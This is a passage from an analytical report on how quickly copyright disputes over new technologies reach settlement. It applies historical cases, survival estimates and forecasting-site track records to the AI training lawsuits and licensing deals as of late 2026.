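| Satellite television | 9 | few | unclear | lawsuits | no | yes |
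| Photocopying in companies | 19 | many | unclear | lawsuits | yes | no |
| Digital audio tape | 5 | few | unclear | lawsuits | no | yes |
| Webcasting | 11 | few | yes | Board's rates | yes | yes |
| Streaming, recordings | under 1, to the last major label | few | yes | no service | no | yes |
| Streaming, songs | 17 | many | yes | lawsuits | no | no |
| Screenwriters and AI | under 1 | few | no | strike | yes | yes |
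| News in Australia | 2, from the 2019 request | few | no | arbitration | yes | partly |
| Records on AM and FM radio | none after 106 | few | no | free use continues | no | no |
| Google Books | none | many | unclear | trial | no | no |
| British AI code | none | many | unclear | old law continues | no | no |

A threat to the user's business is the factor most closely associated with a quick settlement. All eight bargains with such a threat reached terms, five of them within ten years. None of the five without one reached terms within ten years, and three never did. The number of parties also seems to matter. Five of the eight bargains with few parties took less than ten years, compared with one of the six with many.

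Deadlines may do more to finish bargains than to start them. All seven bargains with a deadline eventually reached terms, but only three did so within ten years, because the deadline often came late. Cable operators had been in business for more than two decades before the 1976 Act gave them one.

Whether the law was clear made little difference. Four of the nine bargains with a clear rule took less than ten years, as did two of the five without one. The formula suggests that clear law should help by bringing the two sides' estimates closer together, but it can also leave one side with nothing to gain from a deal, as it has on AM and FM radio. The effect of the backstop is harder to judge, because almost every dispute had one of some kind. There was no deal in the two disputes where failure left things as they were, radio and the British code.

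These are weak inferences. If a threat to the business had no effect on speed, chance alone would put all five quick bargains in the threatened group about 4% of the time (leaving out Australia, where the threat was partial). But the table tests five features, and the chance that at least one of five unrelated features would fit this well by luck is about 20%. The result also depends on individual judgements. Player-piano makers had just won in the Supreme Court, so one could reasonably say that their business faced no threat in 1909. Changing that one entry raises the 4% to 18%.

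The cases aren't independent either, since several involve the same record labels or the same American copyright statute. Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each dispute ended, which may influence the entries. The features also overlap, because a negotiation in which a company needs a few suppliers to survive will tend to have both few parties and a serious threat.

Changes within a single dispute are better evidence, because the parties and the technology stay mostly the same. In each of these cases, the terms changed soon after the consequences of refusing did. American broadcasters offered to pay a royalty on records in 2010, after two committees had approved a bill, and dropped the subject once the bill was no longer a threat. Platforms in Australia signed deals when arbitration seemed close, and Meta stopped paying when leaving had become cheaper. Internet-only radio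 stations reached a general agreement a little over two years after the 2007 webcasting rates threatened to close them.

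## How quickly are AI disputes being settled?

AI developers and copyright owners were signing licences within eight months of ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and the first big lawsuit settled 33 months after the release. Four years on, no licence covers most developers and most owners. The first American appeals ruling on AI training came only in September 2026, and it concerned a legal search tool, not a chatbot.

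### Lawsuits filed and lawsuits settled

Copyright owners are filing suits against AI companies much faster than they are settling them. The law professor Edward Lee's website, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, listed 65 American suits on 5 December 2025 (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*), 85 on 25 February 2026 (*Map of AI Copyright Lawsuits*) and 139 on 31 August (*Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*), an increase of seven to nine a month. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight more in November, so the total in early December is probably around 165.

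Lee's count is a little high because it includes shareholder suits against Adobe and Microsoft, Google's suit against the scraping company SerpApi, and suits against pirate libraries such as Anna's Archive. But that map covers only the United States. In mid-February 2026 he found 26 suits in other countries, and only seven decisions on AI training worldwide.

On the August map, Lee marked two suits as fully settled and two more as settled by some of the companies that had filed them. All four suits date from 2024, so about 6% of the 65 suits on the map in December 2025 had produced any settlement nine months later. The true figure may be higher, because several owners have dropped their suits without giving a reason and some of them may have signed private deals.

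With Brazil's Folha added, the known settlements took this long:

| Suit | Filed | Agreement | Time to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors against Anthropic (*Bartz*) | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 months; 23 to final court approval |
| Voice actors against ElevenLabs (*Vacker*) | August 2024 | by December 2025 | 15 months at most |
| Universal Music against Udio | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
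| Warner Music against Udio | June 2024 | November 2025 | 17 months |
| Warner Music against Suno | June 2024 | November 2025 | 17 months |
| Folha against OpenAI | August 2025 | by early November 2026 | 15 months at most |

None of the AI disputes in this table took longer than a year and a half to settle, compared with seven years for Viacom and YouTube and ten for the journal publishers and Texaco. But the table includes only settled suits, so it leaves out the slow ones that are still pending. A 2024 suit that takes seven years to settle won't appear until 2031.

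### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in August 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought printed books and scanned them. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in San Francisco, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which is the question in most AI suits. He ruled that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not.

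In July Alsup certified a class, so the three authors now represented the owners of every eligible book in two of the pirate collections. About 482,000 books turned out to be eligible. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. Anthropic would therefore owe between about $360 million and $72 billion if it lost. The judge had set the trial for 1 December.

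The two sides told the court on 26 August, fourteen weeks before the trial was due to start, that they had agreed to settle. The settlement was for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, which is four times the legal minimum.

This fits the standard model of settlement well. After the piracy ruling, the two sides had little left to dispute about liability, and class certification multiplied the sum at stake. A 2% chance of the maximum award would alone have added more than $1.4 billion to Anthropic's expected loss, and an award near that size could have put the company out of business. Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the class certification, but it couldn't count on an answer before the trial. Settling also protected Anthropic's fair use win from being overturned on appeal.

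The judge took almost as long to approve Anthropic's copyright settlement as the parties took to reach it. Euronews' *Anthropic to pay €1.3bn in biggest copyright settlement on record* (2026) reported the approval on 21 July 2026. According to The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025), Anthropic pays in instalments, the last in September 2027.

The *Bartz* deal is much narrower than the Google Books settlement that Judge Chin rejected. It pays for past copying, gives Anthropic no licence for future training, and leaves owners free to sue over Claude's output. That made it easier to approve, but it also means the largest copyright settlement on record has no terms another developer could sign up to.

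The August 2026 map shows a dozen other suits against Anthropic by authors, book publishers and music companies, nearly all filed after its settlement. The settlement may have encouraged some of these plaintiffs, though others would probably have sued anyway.

### Record labels and music start-ups

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. Both start-ups generate finished songs from a written description, and the labels accused them of training on the labels' recordings. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies in November. No judge had yet ruled on fair use in either case.

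These settlements look more like the iTunes deal than the *Bartz* one, because the parties agreed on a future product as well as a payment for past use. Udio would move to a service trained on licensed music, where users could make songs but not take them off the platform. Suno would replace its models with licensed ones and restrict downloads. None of the companies published the settlement amounts.

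Warner is the only one of the three major labels that has settled with everyone it sued. On the August map of lawsuits, Universal was still suing Suno, and Sony was still suing both start-ups and had filed a second suit against Udio. Independent musicians and the publisher Round Hill Music are also suing Suno. Each start-up needed deals with only three big suppliers and would struggle without them, conditions that usually go with quick settlement. Yet in seventeen months the labels and start-ups reached only three of six possible deals.

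Folha, one of Brazil's biggest newspapers, ended its case against OpenAI by signing a partnership deal with the company. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running list of news deals and lawsuits, reports that this came shortly after Folha announced a separate deal with Google.

### The cases that have not settled

Thirteen authors sued Meta in July 2023 in *Kadrey v. Meta*, which was heard in the same federal court as *Bartz*. As in *Bartz*, the developer had downloaded pirated books, and on 25 June 2025, two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta on training. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals, but said these authors had offered almost no evidence of such competition. He left open a claim that Meta had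 shared pirated files with other downloaders.

The most important difference is probably that Chhabria had not certified a class. If the thirteen authors had 100 books between them, the largest possible statutory award would be $15 million, which would not threaten Meta. The case was still open on the August map, more than three years after the authors filed it.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, three months after the Authors Guild sued OpenAI. In April 2025 a panel of judges sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, including film and music groups supporting the copyright owners and library associations supporting the developers. By early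 December the Times case had been going for 35 months.

The US government has sided with OpenAI, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI published extracts from 20 supporting briefs and accused the newspaper of seeking "an undeserved payday". Lee, who keeps the map, is among the professors OpenAI quoted. OpenAI left out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikimedia thinks that training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not.

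The size of the potential damages helps explain why the parties haven't settled. According to Rijo, the publishers say OpenAI used 10.8 million works. If a court counted each one separately, which is far from certain, even the minimum award would be $8.1 billion. Sums that large magnify any difference in what the two sides expect, and a supportive brief from the government is unlikely to have lowered OpenAI's hopes. The Times isn't opposed to licensing in principle, since it signed a deal with Amazon in May 2025.

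The oldest dispute began in May 2020, before ChatGPT existed, when Thomson Reuters sued the start-up Ross Intelligence for using headnotes (short summaries of points of law in court rulings) from Westlaw, its legal research service, to build a rival search tool. Dunning and Bepko (2026), in *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, explain that the trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, mainly because Ross was building a direct competitor, and noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI.

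Ross appealed before the rest of the case was over, and lost on 29 September 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the ruling the first by an American appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges played down the case's importance and described it as an "ordinary copyright case", Law360 reports in *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, argues that the court should not have reached the question of fair use, because a plain statement of a legal point can be worded in only a few ways and copyright shouldn't protect it.

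The decision binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, so Judge Stein in New York can take a different view. Ross had closed down by early 2021, which may help explain why six years of litigation led to no deal. With no product, it had no future use to license and could offer only money, which it probably didn't have.

Two other early suits were also still open, without a settlement, at the end of August 2026. Programmers sued GitHub over its coding assistant in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and artists sued the image company Stability AI in January 2023.

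### Licences without lawsuits

The first licence is older than ChatGPT. Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, began supplying OpenAI with images in 2021. The Associated Press became the first big news organisation to license its archive to OpenAI, in July 2023. Most later deals are confidential, but some prices have leaked or appeared in company accounts:

| Licence | Date | Reported price |
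|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | May 2024 | over $250 million for five years |
| Informa's academic publisher, Taylor & Francis, to several developers | 2024 | over $75 million in the year |
| HarperCollins to Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, shared equally with the author |
| The New York Times to Amazon | May 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year |
| News Corp to Meta | 2026 | up to $50 million a year |
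| Times of India's publisher to OpenAI | 2026 | about $5 million a year |
| Indian Express Group to OpenAI | 2026 | about $3 million a year |

The three most recent figures come from Tobitt's list. News Corp's two deals together are worth up to about $100 million a year, while India's second-largest newspaper group gets about $3 million. A publisher's size, its language and how likely it is to sue presumably all affect the price.

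Until 2025, OpenAI signed most of the publicly known news deals. Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies* records that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all signed with publishers in the second half of that year. In 2026 Google signed with Reach and CNN, and Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, found it was quietly extending a scheme that pays publishers according to the value of their content. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported a multi-year agreement on 30 November. Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, had already licensed its content to OpenAI in 2024.

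Publishers can license their work to one AI company while suing another. CNN has licensed content to Google and sued the AI search company Perplexity. News Corp is paid by OpenAI and Meta and is suing Perplexity and the browser maker Brave. One would expect this if publishers sue partly to raise the price of a licence. It also means we can't infer much about how many disputes remain from the number of deals.

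Music companies reached deals later than news publishers, but their deals cover more of the industry. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the start-up Klay announced licences from all three major labels. Film studios have made the least progress. Lionsgate let the video company Runway train a private model on its films in September 2024, and Disney signed a short-lived deal with OpenAI in December 2025 that covered more than 200 characters.

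HarperCollins licensed books for three years of AI training at $5,000 each, and copyright owners in *Bartz* got about $3,000 a book, before lawyers' fees, for past piracy. These are rough prices for books, not market rates. HarperCollins offered only some of its non-fiction backlist, and authors could decline.

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes confidential deals between two companies as the most visible part of the market. A small publisher can learn that a deal exists but not what its terms are. Negotiating with a local newspaper or a freelance illustrator would also cost an AI company more in legal fees than the licence was worth.

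### Collective licences and the Yahoo scheme

A collective licence is the usual answer to that problem. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, the alternative is for a few developers to sign hundreds of thousands of separate deals.

The most ambitious attempt began in September 2025 as the RSL Collective. RSL stands for Really Simple Licensing, a way for a website to state its terms in a form software can read. Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reports that the organisers modelled the collective on ASCAP and BMI. They signed up publishers first and left AI companies for later. Veseling's *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the collective's head of partnerships was telling publishers the opportunity was worth $100 billion.

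On 12 November 2026 it relaunched as the Internet Licensing Collective, a non-profit, with Yahoo's AI answer service, Scout, as its first paying customer. Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*, quotes the launch announcement as claiming more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms.

The money works like this, according to Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*:

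- Yahoo pays one blanket fee for everything in the collective. The fee depends on revenue, so a start-up would pay little at first. Neither side will say how much Yahoo pays.
- The collective divides the money by use. It looks at how much of a publisher's content went into an answer, and whether the answer credits the publisher.
- Checking a fact against an article therefore earns less than displaying its contents. In a passage that Deck (2026) quotes at Nieman Lab, the example of a well-paid use is an answer that sets out detailed election results and credits the Associated Press.

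Yahoo, the collective's first customer, was already one of its backers in 2025 and has a news business of its own, so the deal resembles Rhapsody's early licences from record labels that had invested in it. Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, according to Axios' *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout* (2026). Yahoo is paying for the articles Scout draws on to answer questions, but nobody in this arrangement is paying for the text that trained Claude.

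The consulting firm Mather Economics estimated on the day of the launch that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate comes from a model of how much AI depends on publishers' data. Radio stations paid ASCAP 5% in 1940 and thought it was too much, and an AI developer that expects to win on fair use has no reason to accept such a rate.

Smaller schemes use other methods. The News/Media Alliance, an American publishers' association, negotiates standard contracts that each member can sign for itself, according to Digiday. It has done this with the image company Bria and with ProRata, an AI start-up that gives publishers half its revenue. In July 2024 the Copyright Clearance Center added AI to its annual licence, but only for a company's internal use. STIM, the Swedish songwriters' society, has offered a licence to AI music companies since September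 2025. Members of SPUR, a publishers' coalition that the New York Times joined in 2026, are still trying to agree on common standards for licences (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*).

### What governments have proposed

Legislators could impose general terms without waiting for thousands of contracts, as Congress did for piano rolls in the 1909 Act. Governments disagree about whether owners should be able to refuse the use of their work.

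| Place | Rule or proposal | Can an owner refuse? | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Compulsory licence for AI training, with royalties based on revenue (December 2025) | no | government working paper, published for comment |
| European Union | Training allowed unless the owner opts out (2019 directive); developers must publish a summary of their training data (2025) | yes, by opting out | in force; Parliament asked for payment and fuller disclosure in March 2026 |
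| Australia | No exception for AI training, with paid collective licensing under study (October 2025) | yes | no new law on training |
| United Kingdom | No preferred plan since ministers dropped the opt-out | yes | no bill |
| United States | Bills to help owners find out whether developers used their work, and to let them sue if so | for the courts to decide | none enacted |

India's plan most resembles the old compulsory licences. Developers could train on any work they could lawfully access, and one central body would collect a share of their revenue and distribute it to creators. India's technology industry association objected to paying at all, and creators objected to losing the right to refuse. The European Parliament's request has no legal force, because only the European Commission can propose a law.

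The argument over AI and copyright has started again in Australia. Harfield, who writes for an American copyright owners' group, reports that opposition to a new proposal was growing there in November 2026. The proposal is separate from the news charge that Parliament passed in August.

In the United States, Congress must pass the pending bills on AI and copyright by 3 January 2027, or they will have to be reintroduced. One of them, the TRAIN Act, would let copyright owners demand an AI developer's training records. In March 2026 the White House advised Congress to let the courts decide whether training is fair use, though it said it thought training was lawful. It also suggested letting copyright owners negotiate as a group without breaking antitrust law. Congress usually waits for the industries to agree before it acts on copyright, and the White House's view may give AI developers less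 reason to compromise.

### The three clocks in December 2026

AI companies have reached private deals in every field, and a handful of lawsuits have ended. The litigation as a whole shows no sign of ending, since new suits are filed every week and no appeals court has yet ruled on a generative model.

Whether AI has industry-wide terms is harder to judge. The tables for earlier technologies count photocopying in companies as having such terms from 1978, when the Copyright Clearance Center opened, although few companies bought its licence for years. By that standard, the Internet Licensing Collective would give news and other websites industry-wide terms after 48 months, since a publisher of any size can join and any AI company can apply. But the photocopying licence covered the disputed use, while the collective's first licence covers answers and most of the lawsuits are about training.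 None of the four fields below has industry-wide terms for training, and the only industry-wide AI terms are those Hollywood's unions won from employers.

| Field | Launch to first notable licence | Launch to industry-wide terms | Lawsuit to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and websites | 7 months (Associated Press) | 48 months for use in answers, if the collective counts; none for training | 15 months at most (Folha); *New York Times* open after 35 |
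| Books | 18 months (Taylor & Francis) | none | 12 months (*Bartz*); *Kadrey* open after 41 |
| Recorded music | 36 months until one start-up had all three major labels | none | 16 to 17 months (Universal and Warner); Sony open after 29 |
| Film | 22 months (Lionsgate) | none | none; Disney's suit against the image company Midjourney open after 18 |

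## What do past cases predict for AI, and how have forecasts done?

Earlier technologies suggest that a given creative industry has about a one in four chance of getting industry-wide AI terms by the end of 2035. Legal activity over AI in the United States has about a one in three chance of having died down by then. Both estimates rest on few cases, and choosing different cases can move the first as high as two in three or as low as zero. Forecasters who addressed the AI lawsuits mostly underestimated how long the New York Times case would last. One crowd of forecasters gave the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement a one in four chance in the month it happened.

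### Counting similar cases

Reference-class forecasting starts with how often, or how fast, something happened in comparable past cases, and then adjusts for what is unusual about the new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this order because people who start from the details of their own project tend to underestimate how long it will take.

Censored cases, meaning disputes that were still open when last observed, make it harder to estimate how long disputes last. Leaving them out makes disputes look too short, and assuming that they never end makes disputes look too long. Suppose that of four disputes, one ended after 5 years, another ended after 10, a third was still open when last observed at year 7, and the fourth was still open at year 20.

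The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, counts each open case for as long as anyone observed it:

S(t) = ∏(1 − d/n)

S(t), the estimated share of disputes that last longer than t years, is the product of 1 − d/n over every year up to t in which a dispute ended. Here d is the number of disputes that ended that year, and n is the number still open and under observation just before. At year 5, four disputes were open and one ended, so S is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. The third dispute was last seen at year 7, so only two were under observation at year 10, when one ended. S is then 0.75 × 1/2, or 0.375, meaning that an estimated 37.5% of such disputes last more than ten years. The method assumes that the third dispute had the same prospects after year 7 as any other that had lasted seven years.

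The AI dispute is four years old, counting from ChatGPT's launch, so past disputes that ended sooner are no longer relevant. The chance that it ends by year t is 1 − S(t)/S(4), where S(t) is the share of past disputes still unsettled after t years. For example, if 20% of past disputes had ended by year 4 and 60% by year 10, a dispute still unsettled after year 4 would have a 50% chance of ending by year 10 (1 − 0.4/0.8).

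### When might the law go quiet?

The six durations that Rosenblatt and Singer published are 8, 12, 17, 18, 70 and 71 years. By their definitions all six disputes ended, so S(t) is the share that lasted longer than t. None ended before year 8, so the four years that the AI dispute has already lasted don't change these shares.

With so few cases, the raw shares can be 0% or 100%, which aren't credible estimates. If s of n cases ended, Laplace's rule estimates the share as (s + 1)/(n + 2) instead of s/n, as if there had been one more case that ended and one more that didn't.

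| Years since launch | Date for AI | Disputes over by then | Raw share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | end of 2027 | 0 of 6 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 8 | end of 2030 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% |
| 9 | late 2031 | 1 of 6 | 17% | 25% |
| 13 | end of 2035 | 2 of 6 | 33% | 37.5% |
| 18 | late 2040 | 4 of 6 | 67% | 62.5% |

These percentages are very rough. A standard 95% confidence interval for one case in six runs from 0.4% to 64%. The raw share for the end of 2035 is 33%, but adding photocopying lowers it to 29%, and counting only the four newest disputes raises it to 50%. Using later but defensible end dates for home taping (the 1992 levy) and digital files (the 2026 Supreme Court ruling) lowers it to 17%.

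Laplace's rule also gives a 12.5% chance of legal quiet by the end of 2027. That is much too high, because no appeals court has yet ruled on a generative model, and thirteen months is hardly enough time for one to rule and for the Supreme Court then to decline to intervene.

### When might general terms arrive?

Anyone waiting to buy or sell a licence will care more about the time from launch to industry-wide terms, which can be measured for seventeen American bargains. This excludes union contracts, because the two sides already had a relationship.

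| Bargain | Launch | Industry-wide terms | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital audio tape | 1987 | 1992 | 5 |
| Songs on records | 1901 | 1909 | 8 |
| Satellite television | 1979 | 1988 | 9 |
| Webcasting | 1998 | 2009 | 11 |
| Photocopying for classes | 1959 | 1976 | 17 |
| Songs on streaming services | 2001 | 2018 | 17 |
| Photocopying in companies | 1959 | 1978 | 19 |
| Songs on radio | 1920 | 1941 | 21 |
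| Music cassettes | 1966 | 1992 | 26 |
| Cable television | 1948 | 1976 | 28 |
| Upload sites | 2005 | none | over 21 |
| Google Books | 2004 | none | over 22 |
| Recordings on streaming services | 2001 | none | over 25 |
| File sharing and downloads | 1999 | none | over 27 |
| Carriage fees for local stations | 1992 | none | over 34 |
| Video recorders | 1975 | none | over 51 |
| Recordings on AM and FM radio | 1920 | none | over 106 |

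The Kaplan–Meier estimate works through the list like this:

| Year | Open just before | Reached terms | Share still without terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 1 | 94% |
| 8 | 16 | 1 | 88% |
| 9 | 15 | 1 | 82% |
| 11 | 14 | 1 | 76% |
| 17 | 13 | 2 | 65% |
| 19 | 11 | 1 | 59% |
| 21 | 10 | 1 | 53% |
| 26 | 6 | 1 | 44% |
| 28 | 4 | 1 | 33% |

The estimated median time to reach terms is 26 years, when the share of bargains still without terms falls below half. Counting only the ten bargains that reached terms, and ignoring the other seven, would lower the median to 17 years.

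In two of the seven cases, the owners will probably never get a general deal, because courts ruled for the makers of video recorders and for Google. Removing each case from the count at the date of its final ruling, as if it might still have settled, would change the 2035 estimate by less than one percentage point.

The next table shows how the forecast for a single creative industry moves with the choice of cases.

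| Cases counted | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seventeen | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| The ten that reached terms, plus AM and FM radio | 9% | 18% | 36% |
| Only the ten that reached terms | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| All seventeen, with the earliest defensible dates | 6% | 19% | 31% |
| Only those where failure threatened the user's business | 17% | 33% | 67% |

The fourth row counts webcasting as settled with the first general rates in 2002, song streaming with the rate agreed in 2008, and radio with the 1932 formula. It counts cable's bargain as starting in the early 1960s. On these dates webcasting took four years, so it is excluded, because AI has already gone that long without general terms. Five of the other sixteen cases reached terms by year 13.

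The last row covers six bargains: songs on records, songs on radio, cable, satellite, digital tape and webcasting. Four bargains in which the user faced no such threat (company photocopying, streaming songs, AM and FM recordings, and Google Books) would give 0% at all three dates. Judging whether a business was in danger is easier after the dispute has ended, so the 67% and the 0% are both probably too extreme. Still, whether AI developers are in danger seems to matter more than any statistical refinement.

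There are also several chances for a settlement, because news, books, music and film could each reach terms with AI companies separately. If each had the chances in the first row and the four were independent, the chance that at least one settles would be 22% by the end of 2027, 39% by 2030 and 66% by 2035. They are not independent, since one fair use ruling could affect all four, so the true chance should lie between these figures and those in the first row.

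### How long do copyright lawsuits last?

Most copyright suits end quickly and by agreement. Gibson (2013) described a study of about 1,000 federal copyright suits filed from 2005 to 2008, later published in full as *Copyright's Topography* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2014). Excluding the record industry's suits against individual file sharers, the median suit lasted 294 days, compared with 226 for federal civil suits in general. Almost eight in ten ended voluntarily, and 3.79% went to trial. About half had at least one contested ruling by a judge, as in other civil suits, but those that did had almost twice as many such rulings as other civil suits with contested rulings.

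Published settlement rates vary with the kind of suit. LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Releases 2021 Copyright and Trademark Litigation Report* (2021) puts the rate at 82% for 2018 to 2020, when pornography companies were suing thousands of people for file sharing. In earlier figures from Lex Machina, LexisNexis' legal data business, 90.6% of file-sharing suits settled, according to FindLaw. Managing IP's *US copyright litigation report reveals file sharing cases now outnumber all others*, also citing Lex Machina, gives 64.1% for a group that seems to leave those suits out. In that group, the median suit that went to trial took 2.1 years to get there.

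AI suits are settling much more slowly than usual. The 65 American suits on the tracker's map in December 2025 were all at least 269 days old by the end of August 2026, and many were far older. At the usual pace, close to half of even the newest would have ended by then, most by agreement. Only four had produced a full or partial settlement.

Large disputes are a better comparison. Music publishers sued X, formerly Twitter, in 2023 over songs in its users' posts, and the two sides dropped their opposing suits in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *X and music publishers quietly settle opposing lawsuits*). Shareholder class actions resemble the authors' suits because they also combine many small claims into one that can threaten a company. The median shareholder class action settled in the first half of 2026 had taken 3.7 years, up from 3.3 in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate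 Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends*. The Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI will be that old in the spring of 2027.

The Times case will be three years old this month. Eight lawsuits over earlier technologies were still going at that age:

- LimeWire settled after 5 years, Viacom and the publishers suing Google after 7, and Texaco after 10.
- White-Smith, Williams & Wilkins, the studios suing Sony, and the Authors Guild suing Google all lost in court without a settlement.

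None of the eight lawsuits settled in its fourth year. Three had settled by the seventh anniversary, which the Times case will reach at the end of 2030, and four by the twelfth. Suits that the user won stay in the total, because treating them as censored would wrongly assume they could still settle. The eight are famous partly because they lasted so long, so an ordinary large case may take less time.

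### How did earlier forecasts do?

Several websites have collected forecasts about AI lawsuits. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open combine their users' probabilities. Manifold runs markets in play money, while Kalshi runs federally regulated markets in real money. Saved copies of their old pages exist, but some show prices from before the copy was made.

On 10 June 2023, Metaculus asked whether a US court would, by the end of 2025, fine a company or order it to pay at least $100 million over the use of data to train a large AI model (*Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay*, 2023). Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement before that deadline, but the judge did not give final approval until 20 July 2026 (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026), so on a literal reading no court had ordered the payment in time. The payment may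 also fall outside the question because it was for downloading pirated books, and the judge had already found the training itself lawful.

The creator of a similar question on Manifold, *Will Anthropic be ordered to pay $1B+ in damages*, ruled that a settlement counts as No. If Metaculus ruled the same way, its forecasters scored well because of the question's wording. They were still wrong if they thought an AI company was unlikely to agree to pay that much.

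The Times case has attracted more questions. Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of the New York Times' copyright lawsuit* (2023) offered a settlement, three kinds of court result and "Other". None of the four named outcomes had happened by 31 December 2025, when the question was due to close. Manifold's *Which of these outcomes of the NYT vs. OpenAI lawsuit will occur?* asked when the case would be over, including appeals. Manifold's *Will the New York Times win a case against OpenAI/Microsoft* would also have counted a settlement by the end of 2025 as a win.

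Good Judgment Open's question *Before 1 December 2025, will the parties in Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) opened on 1 August 2025 and closed as Yes on 26 August. The site's users also estimated the chance that a court would restrict OpenAI's training on Times articles before 2026 (*In NY Times v. Microsoft/OpenAI, will a federal court issue any injunctive*, 2025).

The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

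| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court orders a company to pay $100 million before 2026 (Metaculus) | 10% | probably late 2024 | No, read literally | 0.01 |
| The same | 4% | July to autumn 2025 | No, read literally | 0.002 |
| The same | 15.5% | 30 October 2025 | No, read literally | 0.02 |
| The Times and OpenAI settle (Metaculus) | 53.2% | undated early copy | not by the closing date | 0.28 |
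| Times case over by end of 2024 (Manifold) | 34% | before the end of 2024 | No | 0.12 |
| Times case over by end of 2025 (Manifold) | 68% | before the end of 2024 | No | 0.46 |
| Times case over by end of 2026 (Manifold) | 81% | before the end of 2024 | almost certainly No | 0.66 |
| Times case over by end of 2026 (Manifold) | 35% | copy saved December 2025 | almost certainly No | 0.12 |
| Times wins or gets a settlement by end of 2025 (Manifold) | 46% | undated | No | 0.21 |
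| Anthropic settles over pirated books before 1 December 2025 (Good Judgment Open) | 25% | August 2025 | Yes | 0.56 |
| Court restricts OpenAI's training before 2026 (Good Judgment Open) | 20% | 5 December 2025 | No | 0.04 |

The forecast in the last row was worse than it looks. With less than four weeks left and no ruling on fair use in sight, 20% was far too high. The 4% in the second row comes from a list of related questions on Metaculus' *What will be the outcome of Disney and Universal's copyright lawsuit* (2025). The 15.5% is an unweighted average of 104 forecasters, taken from a one-day copy of the question, Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025). Some of the rise from 4% to 15.5% may therefore be due to the method rather than the news about Anthropic.

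The Times case is more like Viacom and Texaco than an ordinary copyright suit, because it is between two rich parties and concerns an unsettled legal question. Any ruling would also lead to an appeal, and a typical federal civil appeal takes 11.5 months, according to court statistics cited in *Tracking The Slow Movement Of AI Copyright Cases* (Davies and Naydonov, 2024). Manifold's early traders may have had ordinary lawsuits in mind when they gave the case a 34% chance of being over within about a year, which seems cautious if the median copyright suit ends in 294 days.

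The traders were also inconsistent. In the later copy of the same question, Manifold shows a 53% chance that the Times would settle for more than $10 million before a verdict but only a 44% chance that it would settle before a verdict at all, even though the second outcome includes the first.

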